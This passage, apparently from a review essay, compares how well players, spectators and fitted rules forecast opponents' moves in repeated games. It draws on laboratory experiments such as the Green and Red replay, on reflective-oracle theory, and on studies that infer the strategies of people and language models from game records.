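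An observer whose prior leaves out the players' actual behaviour can fail as badly as any player. Nachbar points out that a player can defeat any forecasting rule by playing heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. Players who never see the observer's forecasts would follow this strategy only by accident, but players who can see or guess them could follow it on purpose. Publishing a forecast, or acting on it, can therefore bring back the circularity.

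Foster and Young's theorem doesn't guarantee that observers will predict well either. The players in it forecast from public moves alone, so an observer of those moves has no more evidence about a player than the opponent has. Foster and Young say only that average behaviour may look regular from outside. For instance, under fictitious play in matching pennies, the share of heads approaches one half, but knowing that share is little help in predicting the next move.

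### Agents that share an oracle

Leike and colleagues show that players can avoid the circularity too, under strong assumptions. Their agents are computer programs that can toss coins and consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers queries about the output of any such program, including the one consulting it. Given a program, an input and a number p, the oracle returns 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if it outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p.

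The oracle can answer consistently even if a program queries it about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then does the opposite. This is possible because the oracle may answer at random when p exactly equals the true probability. If it returns 1 half the time, the program also outputs 1 half the time, so neither output is more likely and the random answer is consistent.

To solve this, Leike and colleagues first treat every program with access to the oracle as a possible part of the agents' world. They then show that a Bayesian forecaster with a prior over this class also belongs to it. Finally, they show that a program in the class can find a best response by asking the oracle which of two moves is worth more. If the moves are worth the same, the program follows the oracle's random answer. The agents can therefore assign positive probability to opponents who reason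 just as they do.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves the case Kalai and Lehrer had posed, which it says the 2016 paper didn't fully prove. In a known, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable priors over the class come to play close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, impatient players end up randomising about evenly. An observer then has no lasting advantage, because the best available forecast is close to 50/50 for everyone.

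Wyeth and colleagues also explain how the construction avoids the earlier impossibility results. Nachbar's result requires every randomising strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart there, and some don't. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because the class is countable and doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make two moves exactly equal in value, which rational randomising requires.

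No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that eventually become as accurate as anyone likes, but it can't compute how accurate they are at any given point.

Knowing the game also matters. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. Each has a prior that makes any departure from its routine look disastrous, so neither experiments and play never reaches equilibrium. Agents can avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. The randomness makes them explore enough to approach equilibrium even in an unknown game.

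The assumption that all the players consult the same oracle is the hardest to defend. Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify in general but suggest it may be reasonable for partly cooperative systems, such as members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related construction for agents that are part of the world they predict. It also relies on an oracle that can answer questions about the agents' own predictions.

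## Why the record and the method may matter more than the role

In the fictitious play example, the players weighed all of the opponent's past moves equally, while the observer predicted better by looking only at the latest one. A player could have done the same. Cases like this support the third view, that the record and the method matter more than the role.

### Counting past moves

Both rules belong to a family that counts an opponent's past moves and can give recent ones more weight. A move made u rounds before the latest one gets the weight γ^u, where the forecaster chooses the number γ (gamma). After t rounds, the probability of move a in the next round is

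b(a) = Σ γ^u I(a, t − u) / Σ γ^u.

Both sums run from u = 0 to u = t − 1, and I(a, t − u) is 1 if the opponent played a in round t − u and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an opponent has played A, A, B and γ is 0.5. The latest move, B, has a weight of 1, the second A has a weight of 0.5, and the first A has a weight of 0.25. The probability of another B is 1/1.75, or about 0.57, even though the opponent has played A twice as often.

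| γ | Weights of A, A, B | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.14 |

With γ = 1, every past move counts equally, which is fictitious play. With γ = 0, the forecaster is certain that the opponent will repeat the last move, which economists call the Cournot rule. Cheung and Friedman (1997), in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, fitted such rules to laboratory players and found that some had long memories, some short, and others in between.

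Nyarko and Schotter calculated what players in the Green and Red game would have earned by reporting the equal-weight count instead of their own beliefs. They did this for the original experiment and for a version in which players changed opponents every round. The Brier losses below follow from the payments.

| Version | Players' own forecasts | Count with γ = 1 | Players who beat the count |
|---|---|---|---|
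| Same opponent | $4.26 (loss 0.290) | $4.43 (loss 0.262) | 11 of 28 |
| New opponent each round | $4.16 (loss 0.307) | $4.47 (loss 0.255) | 8 of 28 |

So a rule that anyone could apply with pencil and paper predicted better than most of the players, but slightly worse than a uniform forecast, which would have earned $4.50. The count outperformed most players by avoiding their mistakes, and there's no sign that it captured a pattern they had missed.

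The players seem to have overreacted. Their stated beliefs swung widely from round to round and differed from the count by about 0.25 on average. If the count had been the correct probability each time, gaps of that size would have added at least 0.06 to the players' loss. In the original experiment they added only about 0.03, so the players must have tended to depart from the count in the right direction. A forecaster who moved a small part of the way from the count towards each stated belief would have had a lower average loss than either the players or the count.

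Payoffs also support this reading. The best reply to the players' stated beliefs would have earned 4.19 points a round in the original game, against 4.15 for the best reply to the count. The small margin favours the players, who knew something that the count left out. Stated beliefs also beat the count under a linear score, but that is weak evidence because a linear score rewards exaggeration.

Human spectators are not obviously better than players at using a record. Hyndman and colleagues describe their spectators' average accuracy as quite poor. The most and least accurate spectators started with similar beliefs but updated them very differently. They all had the same role, so this is evidence for the third view, that the record and the method may matter more than the role. Rutström and Wilcox also found that asking players for forecasts affected how they played, which a forecasting rule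 avoids.

### Learning from other people's games

A counting rule is useless before the opponent's first move, but a forecaster can still learn from how other people played other games. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2019) used machine learning to predict which move most people would choose in games where each player has three possible moves.

Fudenberg and Liang began with 86 games from six earlier papers. A "level-1" player assumes that the opponent is equally likely to make any move, and chooses the best reply. Predicting this reply was right in 72 per cent of the games, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. A decision tree, which sorts moves by a series of simple tests, did better. In the nine games where the tree was right and the level-1 rule was wrong, people preferred a move with almost the same average payoff as the level-1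 move but less risk. They therefore adjusted the level-1 rule by raising each payoff to a power α, which makes large payoffs count for less when α is below 1.

In Rubinstein and Salant's game, move A pays 30 for certain and move B pays 70 or nothing, an average of 35, so the level-1 rule predicts B, but most people chose A. If α is 0.5, A is worth √30, or about 5.5, and B is worth half of √70, or about 4.2, so the adjusted rule correctly predicts A.

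The adjusted rule was right in 89 per cent of new games with random payoffs. Fudenberg and Liang then used an algorithm to pick 200 games in which it predicted the rule would do badly, and it did. In those games, it was more accurate to predict a move from a Nash equilibrium that both players preferred to any other. A hybrid that chose between the two rules game by game predicted better than either.

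In the April 2019 working paper, Fudenberg and Liang also tested human observers by paying online workers to name the move that most players would choose. The workers saw only the payoffs, yet their most popular answer was at least as accurate as the best decision tree. Their answers were also distributed differently from the players' moves, so the workers weren't just reporting what they would have done themselves. Pooled answers from untrained observers can apparently match a machine-learned rule.

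Later studies used far more data. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 games in which each player had two possible moves. They trained a neural network to predict from the payoffs alone what share of people would choose each move. They scored other methods by "completeness", which is 0 per cent for a 50–50 forecast and 100 per cent for one as accurate as the network.

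| Method | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion, the same in every game | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| Depth of reasoning and noise both vary by game | 97% |

The noise comes from a formula for the probability that a player chooses A over B:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])).

EU is the expected value of a move to the player, and η (eta) measures how reliably the player picks the better of two moves. If move A is worth 1 unit more than move B, a player with η = 1 chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and a player with η = 0.2 chooses it only 55 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that η is lower in complicated games, where people also take longer to decide. A forecaster who uses the same η for every game will therefore be too confident about hard games and too cautious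 about easy ones.

A good method must also account for players who reason about one another. *ElementaryNet* (2025) introduces a neural network that provably can't model such reasoning. The network predicted human choices far worse than GameNet, the leading model for games played once. Adding simulated players who respond to each network's predictions made the two perform equally well.

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) tested whether a language model could predict play in games that nobody had played before. Manning and Horton gave copies of GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning. They chose the mix of instructions to fit the choices of fewer than 200 people in an older game, in which players request an amount between 11 and 20 and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. Months later they defined 883,320 new games,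 drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each.

In an average game, the instructed agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the moves people made as GPT-4o did without the instructions, 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model (which assumes a mix of players who reason to different depths), and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium was the best of the three benchmarks here but had scored poorly in Zhu and colleagues' games, so a method's ranking in one set of games may not carry over to another.

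The instructions also had to describe a reason for behaving a certain way. Manning and Horton give the example of dividing $20 with a stranger. Telling a model to offer between $6 and $9 might reproduce what people do, but that instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. Telling it to be self-interested but fair could work for both amounts.

Players weren't asked to forecast in any of these studies, so the results show that a good method predicts better than the standard theories, but not that it predicts better than participants. The methods also predict what a population will do, not what a particular player will do.

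### Inferring a strategy from a record

Predicting a particular player requires a record of that player. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors that 411 people and four language models played against simple bots. In their system, a language model wrote and revised short programs that forecast a player's next move from earlier moves and results. The best programs predicted people and all four language models better than a uniform forecast or a standard learning model from economics did.

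The simplest accurate program for people models them as tracking how often the opponent has made each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro models it as keeping a separate count for each previous move. The difference matters a great deal against an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors. After ten moves, the opponent has just played rock for the fourth time and will play paper next. Using the same record of ten moves, an equal-weight count gives paper a probability of 0.30, and a count that halves a move's weight with each later move (γ = 0.5) gives it only 0.14. A forecaster who uses that record to count what followed each earlier rock finds that paper came next every time.

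Programs designed for people predicted the language models less well than programs designed for the models did, and vice versa. Someone who has learned to forecast people may therefore need a different method for LLM agents.

In other studies, the forecasting system only watches. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, showed language models a 200-round rock-paper-scissors match and asked them which strategy each side was using. The models chose from a list of 19 strategies and could see up to 50 recent rounds. The table gives the share of rounds in which they named both strategies correctly.

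| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mix that favours rock against always paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two different fixed mixes | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves against a player who counters recent moves | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

There are 361 possible pairs, so random guessing would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time, and no model did noticeably better than that in the last match. A player who counters random moves also appears random to anyone who only adds up totals. To spot the rule, an observer has to compare each move with the other side's previous move, but Claude's written explanations mostly reported overall proportions.

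Wang and Liu had no condition in which a model both played the game and made forecasts, so their experiment can't show whether observing is better than playing. Naming a strategy is also harder than predicting well. For example, an observer who confuses two similar mixes names the wrong one but may still give nearly the right probabilities.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) dropped the fixed list in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain what someone has done so far, then weights the programs by Bayes's rule. Each program gives the action it predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the rest. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each matched step multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and each miss multiplies it by 0.02. A program that matches all 20 observed steps therefore ends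 up with 2,025 times the weight of one that started with the same weight but missed two. ROTE forecasts by combining the predictions of the highest-weighted programs.

Jha and colleagues asked ten people to carry out routines in a grid world, such as patrolling the edge or moving coloured blocks. ROTE and 25 human observers saw the first 20 steps and predicted what came next. ROTE was about as accurate as the observers overall. It did better on some repetitive routines, while the observers were much better at recognising a clockwise patrol or a goal such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE's programs could still predict a scripted agent's behaviour, though less accurately, when the researchers moved the agent to a new layout. But each person acted alone, so the result may not extend to strategic interactions.

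### Thin records, new incentives and opponents who adapt

A short record often fits several strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise four strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move
- win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one

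The best classifier was about 94 per cent accurate on artificial games in which 5 per cent of moves were random errors. Huynh and colleagues then applied it to games between LLM agents. Nobody knows which strategy those agents were following, if any, so the 94 per cent figure may not apply to those games.

The record can be too short to separate the strategies. If two players cooperate for ten rounds, three of the four strategies fit perfectly. All three predict more cooperation, so the next round is easy to forecast. But suppose one player then defects. An opponent who always cooperates will keep cooperating, while one who follows tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift will defect in reply. A forecaster who thinks the three equally likely can only give retaliation a probability of two thirds. No method can determine from those ten rounds whether the opponent will retaliate, but a participant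 can test this by defecting.

A long record can also mislead if the incentives or the language of the instructions have changed since. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or by 10, which leaves the ranking of outcomes and the best replies unchanged. GPT-4o still became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large tended to do the opposite. When told to be cooperative in a game about contributing to a common fund, GPT-4o contributed much more often with instructions in English than in Vietnamese. An outside analyst with records only from English games would have overestimated its cooperation in Vietnamese.

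Opponents may also change because someone is predicting them. Some of the bots in Wang and colleagues' data looked for patterns in the other side's moves and played the move that would beat the one they expected next. These bots are participants that forecast with a counting method, and both people and language models generally won less often against them than against bots with fixed habits. But these bots are also predictable, so an opponent who worked out a bot's forecast could have won every round. The programs that best explained how people and models played suggest that neither reasoned that far.

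A forecaster who expects the opponent to change can lower γ so that old moves fade sooner, but this has a cost when the opponent doesn't change. If the opponent's moves are independent and B always has probability p, the forecaster's average error after a long record adds

p(1 − p) × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

to the unavoidable Brier loss. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, the total loss is 0.25 with γ = 1, about 0.26 with γ = 0.9, 0.33 with γ = 0.5 and 0.50 with γ = 0. Choosing γ well therefore depends on knowing how quickly the opponent adapts, and a short record seldom reveals that.

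## Laboratory games in which observers forecast moves already played

The replay of the Green and Red game comes closest to a direct test, because players and observers forecast the same moves. Palfrey and Wang ran it with 48 Princeton students in six groups of eight. The students first played the game for ten rounds, five in each role, then watched seven of the New York pairs, one after another. In each group, four students forecast the row player's moves in rounds six to ten and the other four forecast the column player's.

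Two groups of observers worked under each of three payment rules: logarithmic, improper linear, and quadratic, which pays according to the Brier loss. Under each rule, the two groups covered 140 moves by 28 players, who had forecast the same moves during their own matches.

### What the forecasts were worth

Palfrey and Wang compared the groups by correlation and by calibration slope. The slope is how many percentage points more often Green occurred for each extra percentage point of stated probability. It is 1 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and 0 for one whose forecasts are useless.

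| Forecasters | Correlation with moves | Calibration slope (standard error) | Green after a 10% forecast | Green after a 90% forecast | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers, quadratic rule | 0.135 | 0.30 (0.15) | 38% | 62% | 0.27 |
| Observers, logarithmic rule | 0.085 | 0.31 (0.22) | 38% | 62% | 0.26 |
| Observers, linear rule | −0.085 | −0.17 (0.11) | 55% | 42% | 0.34 |
| Players | 0.022 | 0.034 (0.15) | 48% | 51% | 0.33 |

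The frequencies of Green come from the straight line that best fits each group's forecasts. The Brier losses are approximations calculated from the published counts of how often players chose Green for each range of forecasts.

Under the two proper rules, observers did better than players on every measure. When these observers' stated chance of Green was ten points higher, the frequency of Green was about three points higher, compared with only about a third of a point for players.

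Even so, no group did as well as the uniform forecast, which loses 0.25. The observers under the quadratic rule had a little information about the moves but were far too confident. Replacing each of their forecasts with the fitted frequency, so that 90 per cent becomes 62 and 10 per cent becomes 38, would have cut their loss to about 0.245. Their information reduced their loss by about 0.005 relative to the uniform forecast, while their overconfidence added about 0.025. The same correction would have left the players at almost exactly 0.25, because their forecasts contained hardly any information.

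The average forecasts were also inaccurate. Column players chose Green in 55.7 per cent of these rounds, but observers expected 46 per cent under the quadratic rule and 48 per cent under the logarithmic rule, and their opponents, the row players, expected 44 per cent. Row players chose Green in 42.9 per cent of rounds, but observers expected 49 and 47 per cent under the same two rules, and column players expected 53 per cent. The observers were closer than the players both times, but still missed by 4 to 10 percentage points. With only 70 moves on each side, errors of this size aren't statistically significant.

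### How much of the gap comes from the role

The gap between players and observers could be partly chance. Palfrey and Wang describe the observers as significantly more accurate, but their calibration tests compare each group's slope only with zero, not with the other groups' slopes. The slope for observers under the quadratic rule exceeds the players' by 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.21 if the two estimates are treated as independent, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

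The two groups also differed in several ways besides their role:

- The players were undergraduates at New York University and the observers were at Princeton.
- The observers had practised both roles. By round six, the players had played only five rounds, all in the same role.
- The observers saw the results of seven matches. By the last one, they had watched 60 rounds between other pairs, while each player had seen only one opponent.
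- Under the quadratic rule, a perfect forecast earned an observer about a dollar and a player ten cents.
- The observers had to keep their forecasts between 10 and 90 per cent, while players could go to 0 or 100.

The limits on forecasts explain only a little of the gap. Moving the players' most extreme forecasts to 10 or 90 per cent would reduce their loss from about 0.33 to about 0.31. Palfrey and Wang made this correction and reached the same conclusions. They also ran sessions in which observers could state any probability. These observers' forecasts averaged 23.8 points from 50/50, almost the same as the players' 24.0, and their correlation and calibration did not change significantly. So observers were naturally about as cautious as players, but they predicted the moves somewhat better.

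The observers' longer record is harder to dismiss, because someone who has watched six other pairs knows more about how people play this game and may forecast the seventh pair better. A player could be given the same record before starting, so any benefit from it is not due to being an observer. Comparing the accuracy of observers' forecasts in their first and last matches would show how much the extra matches helped.

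Players, unlike observers, were also paid for the game itself, so they might have misreported their beliefs to hedge. But Nyarko and Schotter found that about 75 per cent of players' moves were the best reply to the forecast they had just written down. Random choices would have matched half the time, and best replies to a forecast that weighted all past moves equally matched about 55 per cent of the time. This suggests that most players meant what they wrote, but Nyarko and Schotter point out that a player may choose a move first and then state a belief that makes it look sensible, which would produce the same agreement and poor forecasts.

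### The payment rule mattered at least as much

Observers under the linear rule had the same role, practice and record as the other observers, yet they did about as badly as the players. Their slope was 0.47 lower than the quadratic group's, with a standard error of about 0.19, again under the rough assumption of independence. The evidence that the payment rule matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that the role does.

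The linear rule rewards exaggeration, and a third of the forecasts made under it were at the limits of 10 or 90 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under the quadratic rule and 2.5 per cent under the logarithmic rule. Exaggeration raises the Brier loss, but it can't by itself explain the negative slope, because an observer who correctly thinks Green is a little more likely and then exaggerates still forecasts Green as more likely. With 16 students under each rule, the negative slope may be partly due to chance, and chance could have helped the other observers too.

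The two proper rules also produced different forecasts, although both reward honesty. Forecasts averaged 16 points from 50/50 under the quadratic rule and 10 points under the logarithmic one. Palfrey and Wang do not settle on a reason. In a game where the true probabilities are close to even, the more cautious forecasts lost less, even though they correlated less with the moves.

Each observer made every forecast twice, the second time after seeing the forecasts of the three others predicting the same player's moves. Under the quadratic rule, observers changed 37 per cent of their forecasts, on average moving towards the rest of the group. The changes improved 19 per cent of all forecasts and worsened 18 per cent. The average squared error fell under all three rules, but never by a statistically significant amount. Seeing other people's forecasts can't add much when everybody has the same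 record and the moves are nearly unpredictable.

The observers' forecasts also had little in common with the players'. The average forecast of each group of four correlated at 0.17 with the player's forecast under the quadratic rule and at roughly zero under the logarithmic rule. The observers mostly either didn't see what the players were reacting to or didn't think it mattered.

### Spectators at longer matches

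Hyndman and colleagues ran a larger replay at New York University, with 91 spectators. Each watched two matches of 20 rounds and forecast one player's move in every round, under the quadratic rule. The players had three possible moves. These are the payoffs in the first of the two games, with the row player's listed first:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 51, 30 | 35, 43 | 93, 21 |
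| **Row: 2** | 35, 21 | 25, 16 | 32, 94 |
| **Row: 3** | 68, 72 | 45, 69 | 13, 62 |

Unlike the Green and Red game, this one has an equilibrium in definite moves, with the row player choosing 3 and the column player choosing 1. Players can find it by ruling out bad moves. Row move 2 always pays less than row move 1. With row move 2 ruled out, column move 3 always pays less than column move 1, and two more steps of the same kind leave only the equilibrium. The second game also has one equilibrium in definite moves, but players can't find it this way.

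About half of the original pairs settled on the equilibrium. Hyndman and colleagues chose two matches from each game, one in which the pair settled and one in which it never did. In the published version of the study, they measure accuracy as 1 minus the Brier loss, so higher is better and a uniform forecast scores 0.667.

| Match | Average spectator | Fitted counting rule | Spectators less accurate than the rule |
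|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, settled in round 6 | 0.820 | 0.882 | 80% |
| Game 2, settled in round 17 | 0.656 | 0.714 | 72% |
| Game 1, never settled | 0.644 | 0.711 | 85% |
| Game 2, never settled | 0.642 | 0.648 | 44% |

The average spectator did worse than the uniform forecast in three of the four matches. The better result in the fourth is less impressive because forecasting is easy once a player keeps repeating the same move. Someone who gave all three moves equal chances for six rounds, and was then certain of the equilibrium move, would have scored 0.90 there.

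Overconfidence is again a likely cause. Even in the two matches that never settled, 63 per cent of spectators said they were completely certain of a move at least once. Forecasts became more accurate as spectators gained experience in three of the matches, but got slightly worse in the second game's unsettled match.

### Why a fitted rule beat most spectators

The counting rule in the table gives recent moves more weight. Hyndman and colleagues chose its weights to match the forecasts of all the spectators of a match, not the player's later moves, so the outcomes gave the rule no unfair advantage. The rule describes how the spectators as a group responded to the record, without individual fluctuations and errors. Its success suggests that many spectators had roughly the right idea but applied it inconsistently.

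Here, a statistician extracted a common rule from people who never communicated, whereas in the group feedback at Princeton, people saw one another's forecasts and revised their own, with little benefit. The gain from the common rule was about 0.06 in three matches and almost nothing in the fourth, where the player's moves had no apparent pattern and the rule also fell below 0.667.

A more elaborate rule used what each move had earned, or would have earned, as well as how often the player had made it. This rule matched the spectators' forecasts more closely than the counting rule did. It predicted the player's moves less accurately in all four matches, but not by a statistically significant margin. Hyndman and colleagues suggest that people who can't find a pattern in the moves start looking for an explanation in the payoffs.

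### What set the best spectators apart

To find out what good forecasters do, Hyndman and colleagues compared the ten most accurate spectators of each match with the ten least accurate. Both groups started close to a uniform forecast, so they differed in how they used the record of play.

The best spectators gave less weight to older rounds than the worst spectators did. In the match that settled in round 17, the fitted rule for the best ten kept 39 per cent of the weight of past experience from one round to the next, compared with 85 per cent for the worst ten. After three rounds, an observation had about 6 per cent of its original weight for the best spectators and 62 per cent for the worst. The worst spectators were still forecasting the player's old habits after the player had changed them.

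The best spectators' forecasts also stayed closer to a single rule. These spectators assumed that the player would often fail to pick the most rewarding move, while the worst spectators expected more reliable choices. This difference in expectations was statistically significant only in the two matches that never settled.

Some of this is probably skill. Spectators who ranked high in one match tended to rank high in the other. This pattern was clear among those who saw the two settled matches and less clear among the rest. But everyone forecasting a given match saw the same 20 moves, so a method that happened to suit one player would have put its users among the best ten. For instance, forgetting old moves quickly helps in forecasting a player who changes course, but not one who randomises throughout.

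### The players behind the replayed matches

The original players had also stated forecasts in every round, under the same payment rule. *Belief Formation* compares the spectators with each other and with fitted rules, but not with the players. Setting the two groups' accuracy side by side would give a second direct comparison, with students from the same university, but it would cover only four forecasters and 80 moves.

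*Convergence* (Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues, 2012), the same team's study of the players, shows why such matches are hard to forecast. Some players tried to teach their opponents by repeating their equilibrium move, even though their own forecasts made another move more profitable in the short run, hoping the opponent would learn to reply to it. In the first ten rounds, when players departed from the best reply to their forecasts, they chose the equilibrium move 62 per cent of the time in the first game and 46 per cent in the second. Picking at random would give 33 per cent.

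In pairs that converged on an equilibrium, the player who reached it first had typically begun repeating the equilibrium move three or four rounds before it was the best reply to their own forecasts. These players were trying to change their opponent's behaviour. A spectator who assumes that people always choose the best reply to the opponent's past moves will mispredict such players, which may be one reason why the spectators who expected fewer best replies predicted better.

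One failed attempt in the first game shows how differently the two sides can see the same record. The row player chose 3 in each of the first ten rounds. The column player should reply with 1 if confident that this will continue, but before round 11 the column player's stated beliefs still favoured 2. Suppose the column player gives row move 3 a probability of p and row move 1 the rest. Column move 2 is then better than column move 1 when

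69p + 43(1 − p) > 72p + 30(1 − p),

which holds only if p is below 13/16, or about 81 per cent. Allowing some chance of row move 2 would make the limit lower still. So after seeing the same move ten times running, the column player gave it at most an 81 per cent chance of happening again.

In round 11 the row player gave up teaching and switched to 1. An observer who weighted all past rounds equally would have been certain of another 3 and would have thought the column player slow to learn. Both forecasts were wrong, and the observer's was worse. Only the row player could know how much longer the teaching would last, and that kind of knowledge helps players forecast their own moves.

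### Other comparisons point in different directions

In *Value Orientations, Expectations, and Voluntary Contributions in Public Goods* (1996), Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram had people decide whether to contribute to a common fund and matched each spectator to a particular participant, which made the two roles more alike. According to Palfrey and Wang, the spectators' forecasts were more extreme than the participants'. In the main Green and Red replay, the participants' forecasts were the more extreme ones. More extreme forecasts aren't necessarily worse, but the result counts against the idea that people become more moderate when they have nothing at stake. The participants were also biased, because they overestimated how much others would contribute.

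In *Do Players Correctly Estimate What Others Do?*, Huck and Weizsäcker (2002) found the opposite fault in observers who forecast how often people would choose one lottery over another. Their forecasts were too close to 50/50. The people choosing lotteries weren't interacting, so the observers had no strategy to work out. Schotter and Trevino report that average forecasts in this experiment were closer to the truth when observers stated probabilities under the quadratic rule than when the researchers inferred them from bids.

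Observers were overconfident in some of these experiments and too cautious in others. This could be because the experiments differ in the task, the number of people being forecast or how the question was asked. Schotter and Trevino note that Merlo and Schotter (2003) found a difference between players and observers similar to the one in the Green and Red replay, in a somewhat different task.

### Asking players for forecasts can change the game

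In all the direct comparisons, the players had to keep stopping to forecast. Ordinary negotiators and competitors don't do this, so Rutström and Wilcox tested whether it affects play. In their game, the row player earned $3.80 if the moves were Up and Left, 20 cents if they were Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. The column player earned 20 cents whenever the row player earned nothing. Each pair played 36 rounds. Forty pairs made no forecasts, 46 guessed the opponent's next move without being paid for it, and another 46 stated probabilities and earned money for accuracy.

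Paid forecasting changed how row players moved, while unpaid guessing had no clear effect. Rutström and Wilcox then used a learning model to infer from the row players' moves what they had believed at the start:

| Row players | Inferred initial chance of Left | Left actually chosen in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Made no forecasts | 89% | 40% |
| Guessed without pay | 62% | 22% |
| Made paid forecasts | 45% | 35% |

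Players who made paid forecasts seem to have started with much more realistic expectations, and the others needed perhaps twenty rounds to catch up. The estimates are imprecise, especially the 89 per cent, which has a standard error of 29 points. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that row players choose Up almost automatically because of the large prize, and that having to forecast makes them consider how the opponent will respond. Column players had no such temptation, and forecasting didn't change their moves.

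In this study, the beliefs a learning model inferred for a player explained that player's own moves better than the player's stated beliefs did. Palfrey and Wang also cite the study as evidence that players forecast less accurately than simple learning models do, but that comparison doesn't show which was better at predicting the opponent.

Results from other experiments conflict on how much forecasting changes play. Nyarko and Schotter found no effect in the Green and Red game, where neither player can win an unusually large prize. In *Convergence*, Hyndman and colleagues found that 53 per cent of pairs settled in the first game when they had to forecast and 65 per cent when they didn't. In the second game the figures were 50 and 25 per cent. Neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level, though the second came close.

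Schotter and Trevino review three experiments on contributions to a common fund. Asking for forecasts lowered contributions in one, raised them in another and made no difference in the third. Schotter and Trevino think forecasting mostly speeds up learning that would have happened anyway. In the experiment where contributions fell, the gap between players who were asked for forecasts and those who weren't had closed by the end.

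If that is right, the players in these studies were probably better forecasters than players who are never asked to forecast, at least in the early rounds. The Green and Red replay would then understate an observer's advantage over an ordinary participant. A participant could also gain some of that advantage by writing down a probability before each move, particularly when one possible prize is much larger than the others.

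## What direct contact reveals about trust and deception

The players in the replayed matches never spoke to each other. When people can talk, a participant has more information, because they can ask questions, hear promises and watch the other person react. A spectator may see some of this or none.

### Predicting a partner's choice after a conversation

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The evolution of one-shot cooperation*, had 99 students talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. Each student predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were right 11 percentage points more often than chance. Brosig (2002) let students talk in pairs for ten minutes and reported a margin of 8 points over chance.

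Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object to the way both studies defined chance. If forecasters predict cooperation a share p of the time and a share q of players cooperate, random guesses in those proportions are right with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose that 75 per cent of players cooperate and forecasters predict cooperation 80 per cent of the time. Guessing randomly at that same 80 per cent rate would be right 65 per cent of the time, but predicting cooperation every time would be right 75 per cent of the time. Belot and colleagues report that neither group of students beat this tougher standard.

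Their predictions could still contain some information. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a forecaster predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that they predict it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions don't distinguish cooperators from defectors, whatever the base rate. Sparks and colleagues ran three new studies and reanalysed Brosig's data. They excluded players who openly promised to defect, because partners always believed those players.

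| Study | Time to talk | Group size | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 10 minutes | 2 | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| New study 1 | 25 minutes | 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| New study 2 | 30 minutes | 3 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| New study 3 | 10–20 minutes | 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |

Combining these four with the 1993 experiment and another replication gave an odds ratio of 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. So people learn something about a partner's choice from a short conversation, although the results varied a lot between studies.

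However, the information is of little use for forecasting. In the example with 75 per cent cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 means that forecasters are right about 70 per cent of the time, which is better than random guessing but worse than always predicting cooperation. The cooperation rate is 62 per cent among players they expect to defect and 78 per cent among those they expect to cooperate. A forecaster who turned these predictions into well-calibrated probabilities would reduce the Brier loss only from 0.188 to 0.183.

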